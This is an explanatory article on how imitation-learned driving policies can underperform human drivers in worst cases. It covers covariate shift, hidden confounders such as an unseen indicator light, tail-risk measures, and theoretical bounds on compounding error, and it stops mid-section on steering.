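# Worst-case performance gaps between learned driving policies and human drivers

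## How a driving policy is learned from people

A driving policy is the rule a self-driving car uses to turn what it senses into steering, braking and acceleration. The rule is usually a neural network, and its training usually starts from recordings of people driving. In this method, called imitation learning, engineers collect examples of good driving rather than defining it, and adjust the network until it acts as the people did. The person whose driving is recorded is called the demonstrator.

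A policy can match its demonstrators on average and still do much worse than they would in particular situations. The performance gap is the human driver's expected outcome minus the policy's, on one stated measure, so it is positive when the policy does worse. The gap often comes from a problem such as too little data or too small a network, and it will shrink with more data or a larger network. It is harder to close when the demonstrator acted on information that the recording does not contain or the car cannot sense, because more data of the same kind will not help.

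### States, observations and actions

The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The *state* is everything about a situation that affects what happens next, including the positions and speeds of other cars, the layout of the lanes, whether the road is icy, and what the driver ahead is about to do. No car has access to all of that, so the policy works from an *observation*, such as a set of camera images and a speed reading, which may be incomplete or noisy.

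The *action* is what the policy does in response, and its form varies between systems. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulator in which an action is a small shift in the car's position and heading from one moment to the next. The driving model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) produces a longer plan of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature at ten pairs per second, which covers a little over six seconds of driving. A policy is written π(a | o), the probability of each action a given the observation o. For example, a policy might brake with probability 0.9 and carry on with probability 0.1 when there is an amber light forty metres ahead.

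An *outcome measure* grades the result. Researchers call it a reward when more is better and a cost when less is better. Grislain and colleagues subtract one point for every time step in which the car overlaps another vehicle and one for every step in which it is off the road. This is a deliberately thin measure; a car that never moved would seldom lose a point. The *time horizon* is how long the grading goes on. Their scenes last 9.1 seconds, divided into 91 steps, and the length matters, because a failure to brake may cost nothing in the first second and a great deal in the fourth. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the usual way of adding up the rewards r over a horizon of T steps:

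J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T ]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is an average over the situations that the policy's own driving leads to.

### Copying recorded actions

The simplest way to get a policy out of a recording is behaviour cloning. The recording becomes a long list of pairs, each an observation and the action that the demonstrator took at that moment. The network proposes an action for every observation on the list, a loss function ℓ scores how far each proposal lies from the human's choice, and training makes the average loss over all N pairs as small as possible:

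L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

The loss ℓ is typically the squared error for a continuous quantity such as acceleration, and cross-entropy for a choice among separate actions. Cross-entropy is small when the network assigns a high probability to the action the human took. The method goes back to ALVINN, which mapped camera images directly to steering commands. PilotNet later scaled it up with deeper networks and large datasets.

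The best-known weakness of learning from recorded human driving is drift. When a car is slightly off the centre of its lane, its view differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so its next error is a little larger. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such errors can build up until the car leaves the road. Good drivers seldom get into these positions, so the recordings hold few examples of getting out of them. This problem is called covariate shift. Engineers can address it with a procedure called DAgger, in which they let the policy drive, ask an expert for the right action in the situations it reached, and retrain it on the answers. This works, but an expert has to keep supplying answers. Covariate shift would occur even with perfect sensors, so it is a separate problem from missing information.

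### Matching whole trajectories

Adversarial imitation compares longer stretches of driving than behaviour cloning, which scores the policy one moment at a time. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) presents the best-known form of adversarial imitation, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), as a response to covariate shift. In GAIL, the policy drives in a simulator, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the resulting trajectories from human ones.

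*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how training then alternates between two steps. Reinforcement learning first changes the policy so that the discriminator, which is held fixed, scores its driving as more human. The discriminator then trains again on the new trajectories while the policy is held fixed. If training succeeds, the policy ends up visiting each combination of situation and action about as often as people do. Training discourages a slow drift out of the lane because it makes a trajectory easy to tell from a human one. Rahmani and colleagues report that an early application to highway recordings gave more realistic lane keeping and car following than cloning did, particularly over longer stretches. This alternating training requires a simulator for the policy to drive in and is often unstable.

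Both methods use human driving as the standard and don't specify what driving is for, so a policy will learn a demonstrator's tailgating as readily as their good judgement.

### Adding rewards

Engineers can also state directly what the car should avoid. Grislain and colleagues trained policies on about 150,000 recorded scenes, some by cloning alone and others by cloning plus their two-part penalty, which had a twentieth of the weight of the cloning term. They tested both kinds on some 44,000 other scenes. Adding the penalty reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 22.2% to 21.2%, and the share in which the car left the road from 7.8% to 6.7%. When they cut the policy's view to a circle four metres in radius, the penalty reduced road departures from 7.2% to 4.3% and left collisions almost unchanged. The gains are modest, and no carmaker could accept the failure rates of these research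 policies, but the penalty improved on pure imitation even though it describes almost nothing about good driving.

Systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly use these methods in sequence. Yang and colleagues describe imitation followed by "post-training", in which developers refine the policy with rewards, comparisons between better and worse trajectories, or the outputs of a stronger model. Typical rewards cover collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort. For example, NVIDIA's data for *Alpamayo-R1* comprise 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. The model first learns to reproduce the recorded paths, then goes through reinforcement learning. This second stage still uses the human's path, because the score for a trajectory combines its squared distance from that path with penalties for collisions and jerky motion.

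Much of this training is still open-loop, as NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* acknowledges. The model learns from a fixed recording, and nothing it does changes what comes next. In closed-loop training, each braking or steering choice changes the scene that follows. Waymo's driverless taxis do much more than imitate human drivers. The company uses closed-loop simulation with rewards and penalties. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving, and that its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds them. A separate on-board layer also checks each planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

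A few systems do not learn by copying human drivers. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the part of the system that chooses actions, without human trajectories to imitate, though human driving logs still supply the traffic it practises in. On a standard planning benchmark, it scored higher than a replay of the human's own driving. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues go further and train driving agents against one another on purely synthetic data. Such a policy may still do worse than a person would, but it cannot go wrong by copying a person whose reasons were missing from the data.

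### Three sets of senses

Imitation learning involves three sets of information that are easy to confuse. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) uses a separate symbol for each.

The demonstrator perceived what reached their eyes and ears, such as a honk, a glance from another driver, or a flashing light, but not what was in their blind spot.

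The recording sensors record the demonstrator's driving and determine what the training data contain. They may be cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) on a test car, or a single camera on a drone above the road.

Waymo's self-driving cars carry on-board sensors: cameras, which capture signs and the colours of traffic lights; lidar, which measures three-dimensional shape; and radar, which measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Other designs rely on cameras alone, and the industry has argued for years over whether that is enough.

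If a company records people driving its test cars and later runs the same cars without them, the recording sensors and the on-board sensors are identical, but the policy may still lack information the demonstrator had, such as the honk that made them slow down. Grislain and colleagues call the mismatch between demonstrator and car an imitation gap. In one of their examples, a policy that copies driving from clear weather keeps up the same speed in fog, when it should slow down, because no demonstrator showed it how to drive with a short view.

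They isolated the effect in a small maze. The expert always knew where the goal was, while the policy that copied it could see only the cells nearby. The expert never had to search, so the policy never learned to, and it scored below the best possible for its narrow view. When both had the same view, wide or narrow, cloning soon reached the best score. In a matching result, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) prove in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that cloning is sound when the learner acts on the same information as the expert, and that without this condition even a perfect copy of an optimal driver can perform badly.

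### The indicator light

Zhang and colleagues, like Etesami and Geiger, explain the problem with a motorway scene, a version of which is used throughout. A lead car travels in the slower lane, and the demonstrator comes up behind it in the faster lane. In 10% of these encounters (a figure made up to keep the arithmetic simple), the lead car turns on its indicator light and then moves into the faster lane. The demonstrator brakes exactly when the light is on, and there are no crashes. A drone films the scene from above, recording the positions and speeds of both cars but not the light.

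Among encounters that look the same in the recording up to the moment of decision, the car behind brakes in about one in ten. A policy that reproduces the data faithfully will therefore brake as often as the human did, but at random. Usually, when the light is on, the car keeps going and the lead car pulls out in front of it. At other times it brakes for no reason. In Etesami and Geiger's words, the imitator "will accelerate and decelerate randomly", which must lead to crashes.

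More careful training would not fix this, because 0.1 is the most accurate probability of braking that the recording allows. More drone footage would only make that estimate more precise. Other ways of fitting the same data also produce a network that does not respond to the light. A network that minimises squared error would learn the average action and brake very gently in every encounter, and one that always picks the most common action would never brake. Adding a camera that can see the light to the self-driving car would not be enough by itself, because no recorded example connects the light with braking.

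A simulator built from the same footage could hide the fault. In the recording, the lead car changes lane only when the car behind brakes. If the simulator treats that as cause and effect, the lead car always waits for room, and the car behind is safe whether or not it brakes. The random policy therefore never crashes in the simulator, but on a real road the lead car moves over regardless. The light is hidden information, which statisticians call an unobserved confounder, because it influenced both the demonstrator's action and its outcome but is missing from the data. If the simulator modeled the lead car correctly, the policy could learn from a penalty for collisions to slow down in every such encounter, which is safer than the clone and slower than the human.

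On real roads, though, people miss indicator lights, other drivers forget to use them, and a lead car may edge towards the line before it changes lanes, a movement a drone would record. Etesami and Geiger tested some of their methods on real drone recordings from German motorways, but they had no record of when indicator lights were on, so they left the lights out of that test and simulated the indicator scene instead.

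The scene raises three questions. How large can the performance gap be, given only what the recording shows and some stated assumptions about what it leaves out? If an extra sensor, such as a camera that can make out indicator lights or a microphone that picks up horns, provably lowers the largest possible gap, is that reason enough for a regulator to require it? And to check that a car meets the requirement, what would someone need to know about human drivers, such as how often they notice the light and what they do when they miss it?

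## What counts as a worst-case gap

The human driver can be treated as a policy, H, like any other. Let M be an environment, meaning the roads, the weather and the behaviour of everyone else on them, and let J_M(π) be the expected total reward that policy π earns in M. In symbols, the performance gap is

Δ(π, M) = J_M(H) − J_M(π)

If the measure counts something bad, such as crashes, the gap is instead the car's value minus the human's, so a positive number still means the car does worse.

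### Different driving and worse driving

A car can drive very differently from a person and do no worse, for example by keeping to the slow lane all the way to the airport. It can also do worse while driving similarly. The cloned policy in the indicator scene crashes even though it brakes exactly as often as the demonstrator.

In *WOD-E2E*, Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,021 short recordings of unusual driving and had trained raters score, from 0 to 10, three possible paths through a critical moment. Among 19 models submitted for testing, closeness to the recorded path only mildly tracked the score based on these ratings. One model had an average distance error of 2.8 metres, among the smallest, but scored well below most of the others. Another strayed further from the recordings than many and scored near the top. The raters judged planned paths rather than what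 happened next, so their score is only a stand-in for an outcome, though a closer one than distance.

A gap can also be one-sided or two-sided. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses a two-sided loss for imitation, |J(H) − J(π)|, which is zero only when the two policies perform equally well. On this measure, a car that crashes 50% less often than a person has the same gap as one that crashes 50% more often. A two-sided gap suits the simulated traffic in a test, because a driver who never errs is a poor model of people. A safety requirement needs a one-sided gap, which doesn't penalise a car for driving better than a person.

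### Averages, tails and maxima

The most familiar worst-case gap is the largest gap across a list of situations s, or max over s of Δ(π, s). It can be much larger than the average gap because difficult situations are rare. When Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs, their software flagged 6,888 miles as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it flagged, or roughly 0.03% of the driving.

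The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. The car has no microphone. Crash rates are per million encounters, and the gap is the car's rate minus the human's.

| Scenario | Share of encounters | Human crashes | Car crashes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following other traffic | 70% | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Crossing a junction | 25% | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Merging in heavy rain | 4.9% | 100 | 90 | −10 |
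| Crossing a junction as a hidden ambulance approaches, siren on | 0.1% | 200 | 5,200 | +5,000 |

Weighting each gap by its share gives a mean gap of −4.2 − 5.0 − 0.5 + 5.0, or about −4.7. The car has around a fifth fewer crashes than the human overall, so anyone who looked only at the average would approve it, even though the maximum gap is 5,000.

Two measures from finance deal with the bad end of a range of results. The *value at risk* at level α is a quantile, the smallest number z such that the gap is at most z in a share α of cases:

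VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α }

The *conditional value at risk*, CVaR_α, is the average gap over the worst 1 − α of cases. In the table, the value at risk at 99% is −6, because 99.9% of encounters have a gap of −6 or less, so it doesn't reflect the ambulance cases at all. The worst 1% of encounters contains all of the ambulance cases (0.1% of all encounters) and some ordinary traffic (0.9%), so the conditional value at risk is 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × (−6), or about 495. This tail gap includes the ambulance cases without depending on them alone.

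Worst cases also arise by chance within a single scenario, because the same manoeuvre can end well or badly depending on what others do. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes a planner that predicts how each candidate path would score in a range of possible futures, averages the lowest scores, and marks the path down according to how far that average falls below the overall mean. Nobody can put a person and a car through the same instant on a real road, so this kind of gap has to be calculated by averaging the worst outcomes for each separately and subtracting. If C measures how badly a single encounter ends, the gap is CVaR_α(C for the car) − CVaR_α(C for the human), where CVaR_α is the average of C over the worst outcomes.

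### What else can vary

A worst case can also range over the behaviour of other road users. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes training as a game in which a second network steers the surrounding traffic so as to make the car do badly:

max over π, min over ψ in Ψ, of J_ψ(π)

Here ψ is one way the other road users could behave, and Ψ is the set of physically plausible behaviours. The inner step finds the traffic in which the car does worst, which may not be the traffic in which it does worst *compared with a person*. The largest gap between the two is the maximum over ψ in Ψ of J_ψ(H) − J_ψ(π). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car boxed in by traffic, whose driver can do nothing to rule out being hit. If a person would be hit just as often in that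 position, the gap there is zero.

When the recording lacks something the demonstrator knew, many different environments fit it equally well, and the worst case is the maximum of Δ(π, M) over all of them. Suppose the data in a variant of the indicator scene fit two environments. In environment A, the lead car is about to pull out, so the car behind must brake. In environment B, the lead car will stay where it is, but a van is following so closely that braking causes a crash. The human can tell A from B and never crashes, but the learned policy lacks the information to distinguish them.

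If the policy is chosen after the environment is fixed, the gap is zero in both cases, because the best policy is to brake in A and carry on in B. If the policy is chosen first, always braking fails in B and never braking fails in A. The best compromise is then to brake half the time, which gives a gap of half a crash per encounter in either environment.

max over M, min over π, of Δ(π, M) = 0

min over π, max over M, of Δ(π, M) = ½

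The first number can never exceed the second. A manufacturer has to choose its software before it knows which environment it is in, so the second number is the one that matters for design. Lazzati and Metelli use the same quantity, with unknown rewards in place of unknown environments, to measure how uninformative a dataset is for a given purpose. If even the best policy's worst-case gap exceeds the permitted threshold, no policy can meet the guarantee, and the manufacturer needs either more data or a weaker guarantee. For a car that already exists, the policy is fixed, so its worst-case gap is the maximum over M.

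The worst case can also be taken over outcome measures, as max over r of Δ_r(π), where r ranges over the acceptable ways of grading a drive. The choice of measure can change the sign of the gap. A common score in the driving simulator CARLA multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested this score in a corridor blocked by two parked cars. One agent scraped through and averaged 52.2, while the agents that stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A person who sensibly stopped would probably have scored lower than the agent that hit the parked cars.

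Finally, H can vary. Taking the maximum of J(h) − J(π) over a group of drivers h compares the car with the best driver in the group, which is a much harder test than comparing it with the average driver. Which human should set the standard is a separate question.

### When the driver's goals are unknown

A recording shows what a driver did but not what they were trying to achieve. A driver who stays in the right-hand lane may think it is safer, or may be leaving at the next exit. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain the recorded driving. There are always infinitely many such rewards, so the worst case has to range over the goals the driver might have had.

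An older way of handling this starts from a list of features, numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the situation, such as whether the car is in the left lane or in a collision. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights w. Let μ(π) be the expected total of each feature over a drive, with later moments counting for less. The gap between demonstrator and policy is then w · (μ(H) − μ(π)). In 2004 Abbeel and Ng used this to show that a policy whose feature totals are close to the demonstrator's must earn nearly the same reward, whatever the weights. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a tighter version. If the sizes of the weights add up to 1, the worst possible goal puts all the weight on the single feature where the two drivers differ most, so

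gap ≤ max over j of |μ_j(H) − μ_j(π)|

This feature-count bound holds for every goal the features can express, including absurd ones. It gives a driver who cares only about being in the middle lane the same weight as one who cares about not crashing.

Brown and Niekum's own method concentrates on goals that are plausible given the driving. It assumes that the demonstrator usually picks good actions and sometimes poor ones. The probability of action a in situation s is proportional to exp(c · Q(s, a)), where Q is the total reward expected from taking that action and driving perfectly afterwards. The more the demonstrator is trusted, the higher c is set. At c = 0 the demonstrator's actions are random, and as c grows they approach perfection. Combining this formula with a prior, which Brown and Niekum take to be uniform, gives the probability of every possible set of weights given the demonstrations.

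The computer then draws many sets of weights from that distribution. For each one, R, it works out the best achievable driving and the policy's loss:

Z = V*(R) − V^π(R)

where V*(R) is the expected total reward of the best policy under R, and V^π(R) that of the policy being tested. It sorts the losses and reads off a high quantile. With 1,000 independent draws, the natural estimate of the 95% value at risk is the 950th smallest loss. To be 95% confident that the luck of the draw has not made the figure too low, the method takes the 961st instead. The two percentages mean different things. One is about which goals to guard against, and the other is about sampling error.

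The loss Z compares the policy with the best possible driving for the demonstrator's goals. The demonstrator can't beat the best policy, so Z is at least as large as the policy's gap to the demonstrator, and any upper bound on Z is also an upper bound on that gap. This reasoning works only if the best policy can use everything the demonstrator could see. In Brown and Niekum's set-up it can, so their bound covers unknown goals but not hidden information.

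Brown and Niekum tested the method on a simple simulated motorway with three lanes and a strip of off-road on each side. The car moves faster than the traffic and can stay in its lane or move left or right. The only demonstration was 100 consecutive steps in which the car changed lanes at random without hitting anything or leaving the road. They bounded the loss of three policies. With their settings, no loss can exceed 10, and the results below are averages over 20 runs.

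| Test policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Sampling bound (95% value at risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe policy last, below one that deliberately rams people, because it measures how differently a policy drives from the demonstrator, not how much worse. The demonstrator used all three lanes and the safe policy mostly used one, and this difference is larger than any difference in collisions, which occur only some of the time. The sampling method ranks the policies correctly because it accounts for what the demonstrator probably valued. Their actions make it likely that they cared about collisions and unlikely that they cared much about lanes.

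In this small experiment, a program rather than a person produced the demonstration, and the test could check only the ranking because there was no true reward to compare against. Brown and Niekum also checked the bounds against the true loss in 200 random grid worlds, small mazes whose true rewards they knew. The 95% bound was at or above the true loss 98% of the time, and after one demonstration it averaged 0.94, compared with 143 for an earlier theoretical guarantee. But when the demonstrator made a fifth of its moves at random and the method's confidence in the demonstrator was set too high (c = 50), the bound often fell below the true loss. Human drivers also make mistakes, so the reliability of this kind of bound depends on how accurately their error rate is estimated.

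### What followed

A companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017), proposes using the bound to evaluate a policy, to improve it, and to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. Later work took up the last two ideas. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the bound to choose which demonstrations to ask for next. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random, which turns an arbitrary number into a percentage. Their robot stops asking for demonstrations once the bound falls below a percentage the user sets. They tested it in four simulated settings, including one driving task.

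*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) replaces value at risk with a blend of conditional value at risk and the average. Value at risk ignores how bad outcomes get beyond the quantile, as with the ambulance in the table, and finding the policy with the best value at risk is computationally intractable in general. Conditional value at risk has neither problem. The blend includes the average because a policy optimised only for unlikely disasters can become far too cautious, like a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains how a policy optimised for this blend can still outperform its demonstrator, by copying them where their goals are unclear and improving on them where the goals are clear.

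*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these methods, which handles much larger problems by replacing the slow sampling with a neural network that estimates the whole distribution at once. The method learned a simulated highway task from a handful of demonstrations, and two Atari games from raw pixels. The paper reports tail results only for grid worlds. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible under the true reward, optimising for the worst tenth of plausible goals raised the result in that tenth only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, while the average over all plausible goals fell from 106.4 to 89.6. (The average can exceed 100 because some plausible goals offer more reward than the true one.) None of this work bounds the worst-case performance of a car on public roads.

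### The worst case needs a limit

One objection to all of these maxima is that they depend on which scenarios someone chooses to include. Some limit is necessary because, without one, the worst case is the same catastrophe for every car.

When goals are expressed as reward weights, doubling every weight doubles the loss. The loss can therefore be anything from zero to infinity unless the total size of the weights is fixed, as Brown and Niekum do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that without a limit on the rewards, the worst case is infinite for every policy, so it can't be used to choose between them. They add that it isn't clear what bias each choice of limit introduces.

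*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that to guarantee never hitting the vehicle in front, a car would have to assume that vehicle might brake as hard as the hardest-braking vehicle in the world. The car would be safe, but it would stay so far back that it would be nearly useless.

Measuring the gap between the car and a human driver, rather than the car's record alone, rules out some of these catastrophes, because a crash that no human could avoid doesn't add to the gap. Others remain, because one can always imagine a town where hazards can be detected only by sound. A person would drive well there, but a car without a microphone would crash at nearly every encounter, so the gap would be close to its maximum. Every car without a microphone would therefore have the same worst-case gap, however well it drives elsewhere.

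In practice, engineers limit the set to what they can reasonably expect. Under IEEE 2846-2022, an industry standard, designers assume "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour from other road users, but the standard doesn't set the numbers. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes them from the most extreme values in almost three hours of drone footage of a university campus in Aachen. The hardest braking by a vehicle with another car behind it was 2.01 m/s², from 328 cases. An ordinary car can brake about four times as hard on a dry road, so a worst case based on this figure leaves out emergency stops. From 50 km/h, the speed limit there, a car needs about 48 metres to stop at the lower rate and 12 at the higher.

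The maximum gap also depends on how the list divides up the scenarios. If the invented table combined the ambulance encounters and the other junctions in one row, the rare +5,000 and the common −20 would cancel exactly, and the maximum gap would fall from 5,000 to zero. The car would then appear no worse than a human in any scenario, even though its driving hadn't changed.

The limit is a choice, as the objection says, but evidence can show which choices are worse. A single recorded emergency stop is enough to refute the braking limit from Aachen. Reporting the gap for several sets, from narrow to wide, also helps readers see where the result starts to depend on the limit. Whoever sets the requirement should settle the list of scenarios before the car is tested, because a manufacturer writing its own list would have an incentive to merge the scenarios that its car handles badly.

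## Bounds when the car sees what the driver saw

The clone in the indicator scene failed because the drone's recording left out the light. Suppose instead that the recording and the car's sensors both capture it, and that the car senses everything else the driver used. Any remaining difference between the car and the human then comes from limited data or imperfect training. A car that drives almost exactly as the human does will get almost the same results, and we can calculate how far apart those results can be.

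### From similar driving to similar outcomes

The calculation needs a number for how differently two drivers behave. The usual choice is the *total variation distance*, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the same list of possibilities x:

D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

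In the indicator scene, the light is on in 10% of encounters, and the human brakes exactly when it is on. Suppose a car that can see the light brakes 98% of the time when it is on and 1% of the time when it is off. It fails to brake when the human would in 0.2% of all encounters and brakes needlessly in 0.9%, so its distance from the human is 0.011. The original clone, which brakes at random in 10% of encounters, makes each kind of error in 9% of them, so its distance is 0.18. These distances are reliable only if the data used to calculate them include everything the human acted on. The drone's recording omits the light, so anyone who used it to calculate the clone's distance would get zero.

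For a whole drive of T steps, let ρ(s, a) be the share of time steps that a driver spends in state s taking action a, averaged over many drives. Let ε be the total variation distance between the car's ρ and the human's, c_max the largest possible cost of a single step, and v the expected total cost of a drive. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, derive the bound

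|v(car) − v(human)| ≤ 2 ε T c_max

The proof is short. The expected cost of a drive is T times the average cost of a step, and the average cost of a step is the sum over all states of ρ(s) c(s), where ρ(s) is the share of time spent in s. The difference between the two drivers is therefore

T × Σ (ρ_car(s) − ρ_human(s)) c(s)

Since c(s) is at most c_max in every state, this is at most T c_max Σ |ρ_car(s) − ρ_human(s)|. The sum is twice the total variation distance between the two drivers' state distributions. Ignoring actions can't increase the distance between the drivers' distributions, so the sum is at most 2ε.

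If ε = 0.001, T = 200 (20 seconds at ten steps per second) and each step in a collision or off the road has a cost of 1, the bound is 2 × 0.001 × 200 × 1 = 0.4. The car's expected cost is then within 0.4 steps of the human's, out of a possible 200. The bound is linear in T, so a drive twice as long would double it. When costs can't be negative, as here, the factor of 2 is unnecessary and the bound falls to 0.2.

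Like the feature-count bound, the inequality holds whatever the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and it is loose for the same reason. For the car that sees the light, treating each encounter as a single step gives a bound of 0.022 crashes per encounter, while the true gap is 0.002. The bound is higher than the gap because the distance counts needless braking as heavily as a failure to brake.

A bound of 0.4 is also far too weak for a safety requirement. Guaranteeing no more than one extra step in collision per million such drives would require an ε of 2.5 billionths. A difference that small would appear about once in 400 million steps, or 11,000 hours of the car driving itself. Measuring it across a realistic number of states would take far longer.

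### How copying errors compound

The ε in the linear bound is the policy's error rate in the situations that the car's own driving leads to, so measuring it requires letting the car drive, on a road or in an accurate simulator. Developers can more easily measure how often the policy's choice differs from the human's in situations taken from human recordings. This second error rate guarantees much less, because one mistake can take the car outside the recorded situations, a problem known as covariate shift.

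Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple account of what can follow. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step and is lost after its first error, paying a cost of 1 for every remaining step. An error at the first step costs T, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected cost is at most

ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2

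For ε = 0.001 and T = 200, this is 20.1 steps. Doubling the horizon to 400 raises it to 80.2, about four times as much. Ross and Bagnell proved the general version in 2010. When the human always acts the same way in the same situation, the gap is at most εT² and never more than T. This quadratic growth is the *compounding error* of behaviour cloning.

Most driving errors are less serious than this, because a car a little off its line can steer back. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes how theorists account for this with a recoverability parameter, μ, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With DAgger's expert corrections, the bound is roughly μTε instead of T²ε, so it is linear in T if every mistake is easy to correct. But μ is a maximum over all situations, so a single cliff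 edge without a barrier can raise it to T and make the bound quadratic again.

### How many recordings are enough

A better learning method might seem to be the answer to compounding errors. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any method could do from N recorded drives in a world with |S| possible states, if the right action in one state says nothing about the right action in another, or at another time step. They proved that in the worst case the gap is at least about

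|S| T² / N

with a constant factor left out. The reason is that the chance of meeting, at any given step, a state that no recording had visited at that step can be as large as about |S|/N. There the policy has to guess, and a wrong guess can cost the rest of the drive. The limit holds even if the learner may question the expert as it drives. Plain behaviour cloning already achieves it when the expert is consistent, so no other method can do better in every world.

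With an exact model of how the world responds to each action, the lower limit falls to |S|T/N, and Rajaraman and colleagues give a method that achieves |S|T^1.5/N. With 10,000 states and 200 steps, bringing |S|T²/N down to one step takes 400 million recorded drives, while |S|T/N needs only 2 million. These formulas omit constants, so only the ratio between the two figures is informative, but it shows how valuable an accurate simulator could be.

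A driving network doesn't learn a separate rule for each moment, though. It applies the same weights throughout the drive, and what it learns at one step carries over to the others. Foster and colleagues show that this can remove the quadratic growth. Their result assumes that the expert is consistent, that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, a form of the cross-entropy that many systems use already. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is then at most

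8 R ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and R is the largest total reward a drive can earn. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the bound is linear. With a million candidate policies and T = 200, about 28,000 recorded drives guarantee a gap of at most one step with 95% confidence. Real networks can represent vastly more than a million policies, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for a car.

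The proof avoids compounding by treating each drive as a whole. Until their first disagreement, the policy and the expert pass through the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is driving. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate that chance. A disagreement can still ruin the rest of the drive, but the resulting loss is at most R. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer horizons did not make the imitator worse. In a simple car-racing task, longer horizons had only a mild effect.

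Human driving breaks the assumptions because people are inconsistent, and two good drivers may choose different gaps in the same traffic. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert's choices vary at random, the number of recordings needed can grow with T² again, even if the learner can question the expert. The number grows linearly if no single action can change the outcome by much.

It may also be that no candidate policy drives exactly as the human does. Rohatgi and Block (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training which scores one step at a time must then, in the worst case, multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows in proportion to the horizon. Other methods can avoid this in principle, but may need far more computation. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which cloning got much worse as the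 horizon rose from 50 to 450 steps, and DAgger less so. It attributes the growth mainly to the mismatch between policy and expert, not to a shortage of data. The policies in those experiments saw less than the expert they copied, so even the best of them could not have matched it.

Imitation is harder if the car has to match a version of the demonstrator who never slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who acts well except that, with probability η at each step, a random error replaces the intended action. The number of drives needed to match the error-free expert over T steps from recordings alone grows roughly like (1 − η)^−(T+2). Over 200 steps, that is a factor of about 8 if the expert slips in 1% of steps, and about 32,000 if they slip in 5%. Asking the expert what to do in situations the policy has reached reduces the growth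 to about T². If the car only has to match the demonstrator as recorded, slips included, the extra difficulty doesn't arise.

### Steering is harder to copy than braking

Counting disagreements works for a choice such as whether to brake, but not for steering, because two drivers never turn the wheel by exactly the same angle and so disagree at every step. The natural measure for steering is the size of the difference, and small differences can grow over time.

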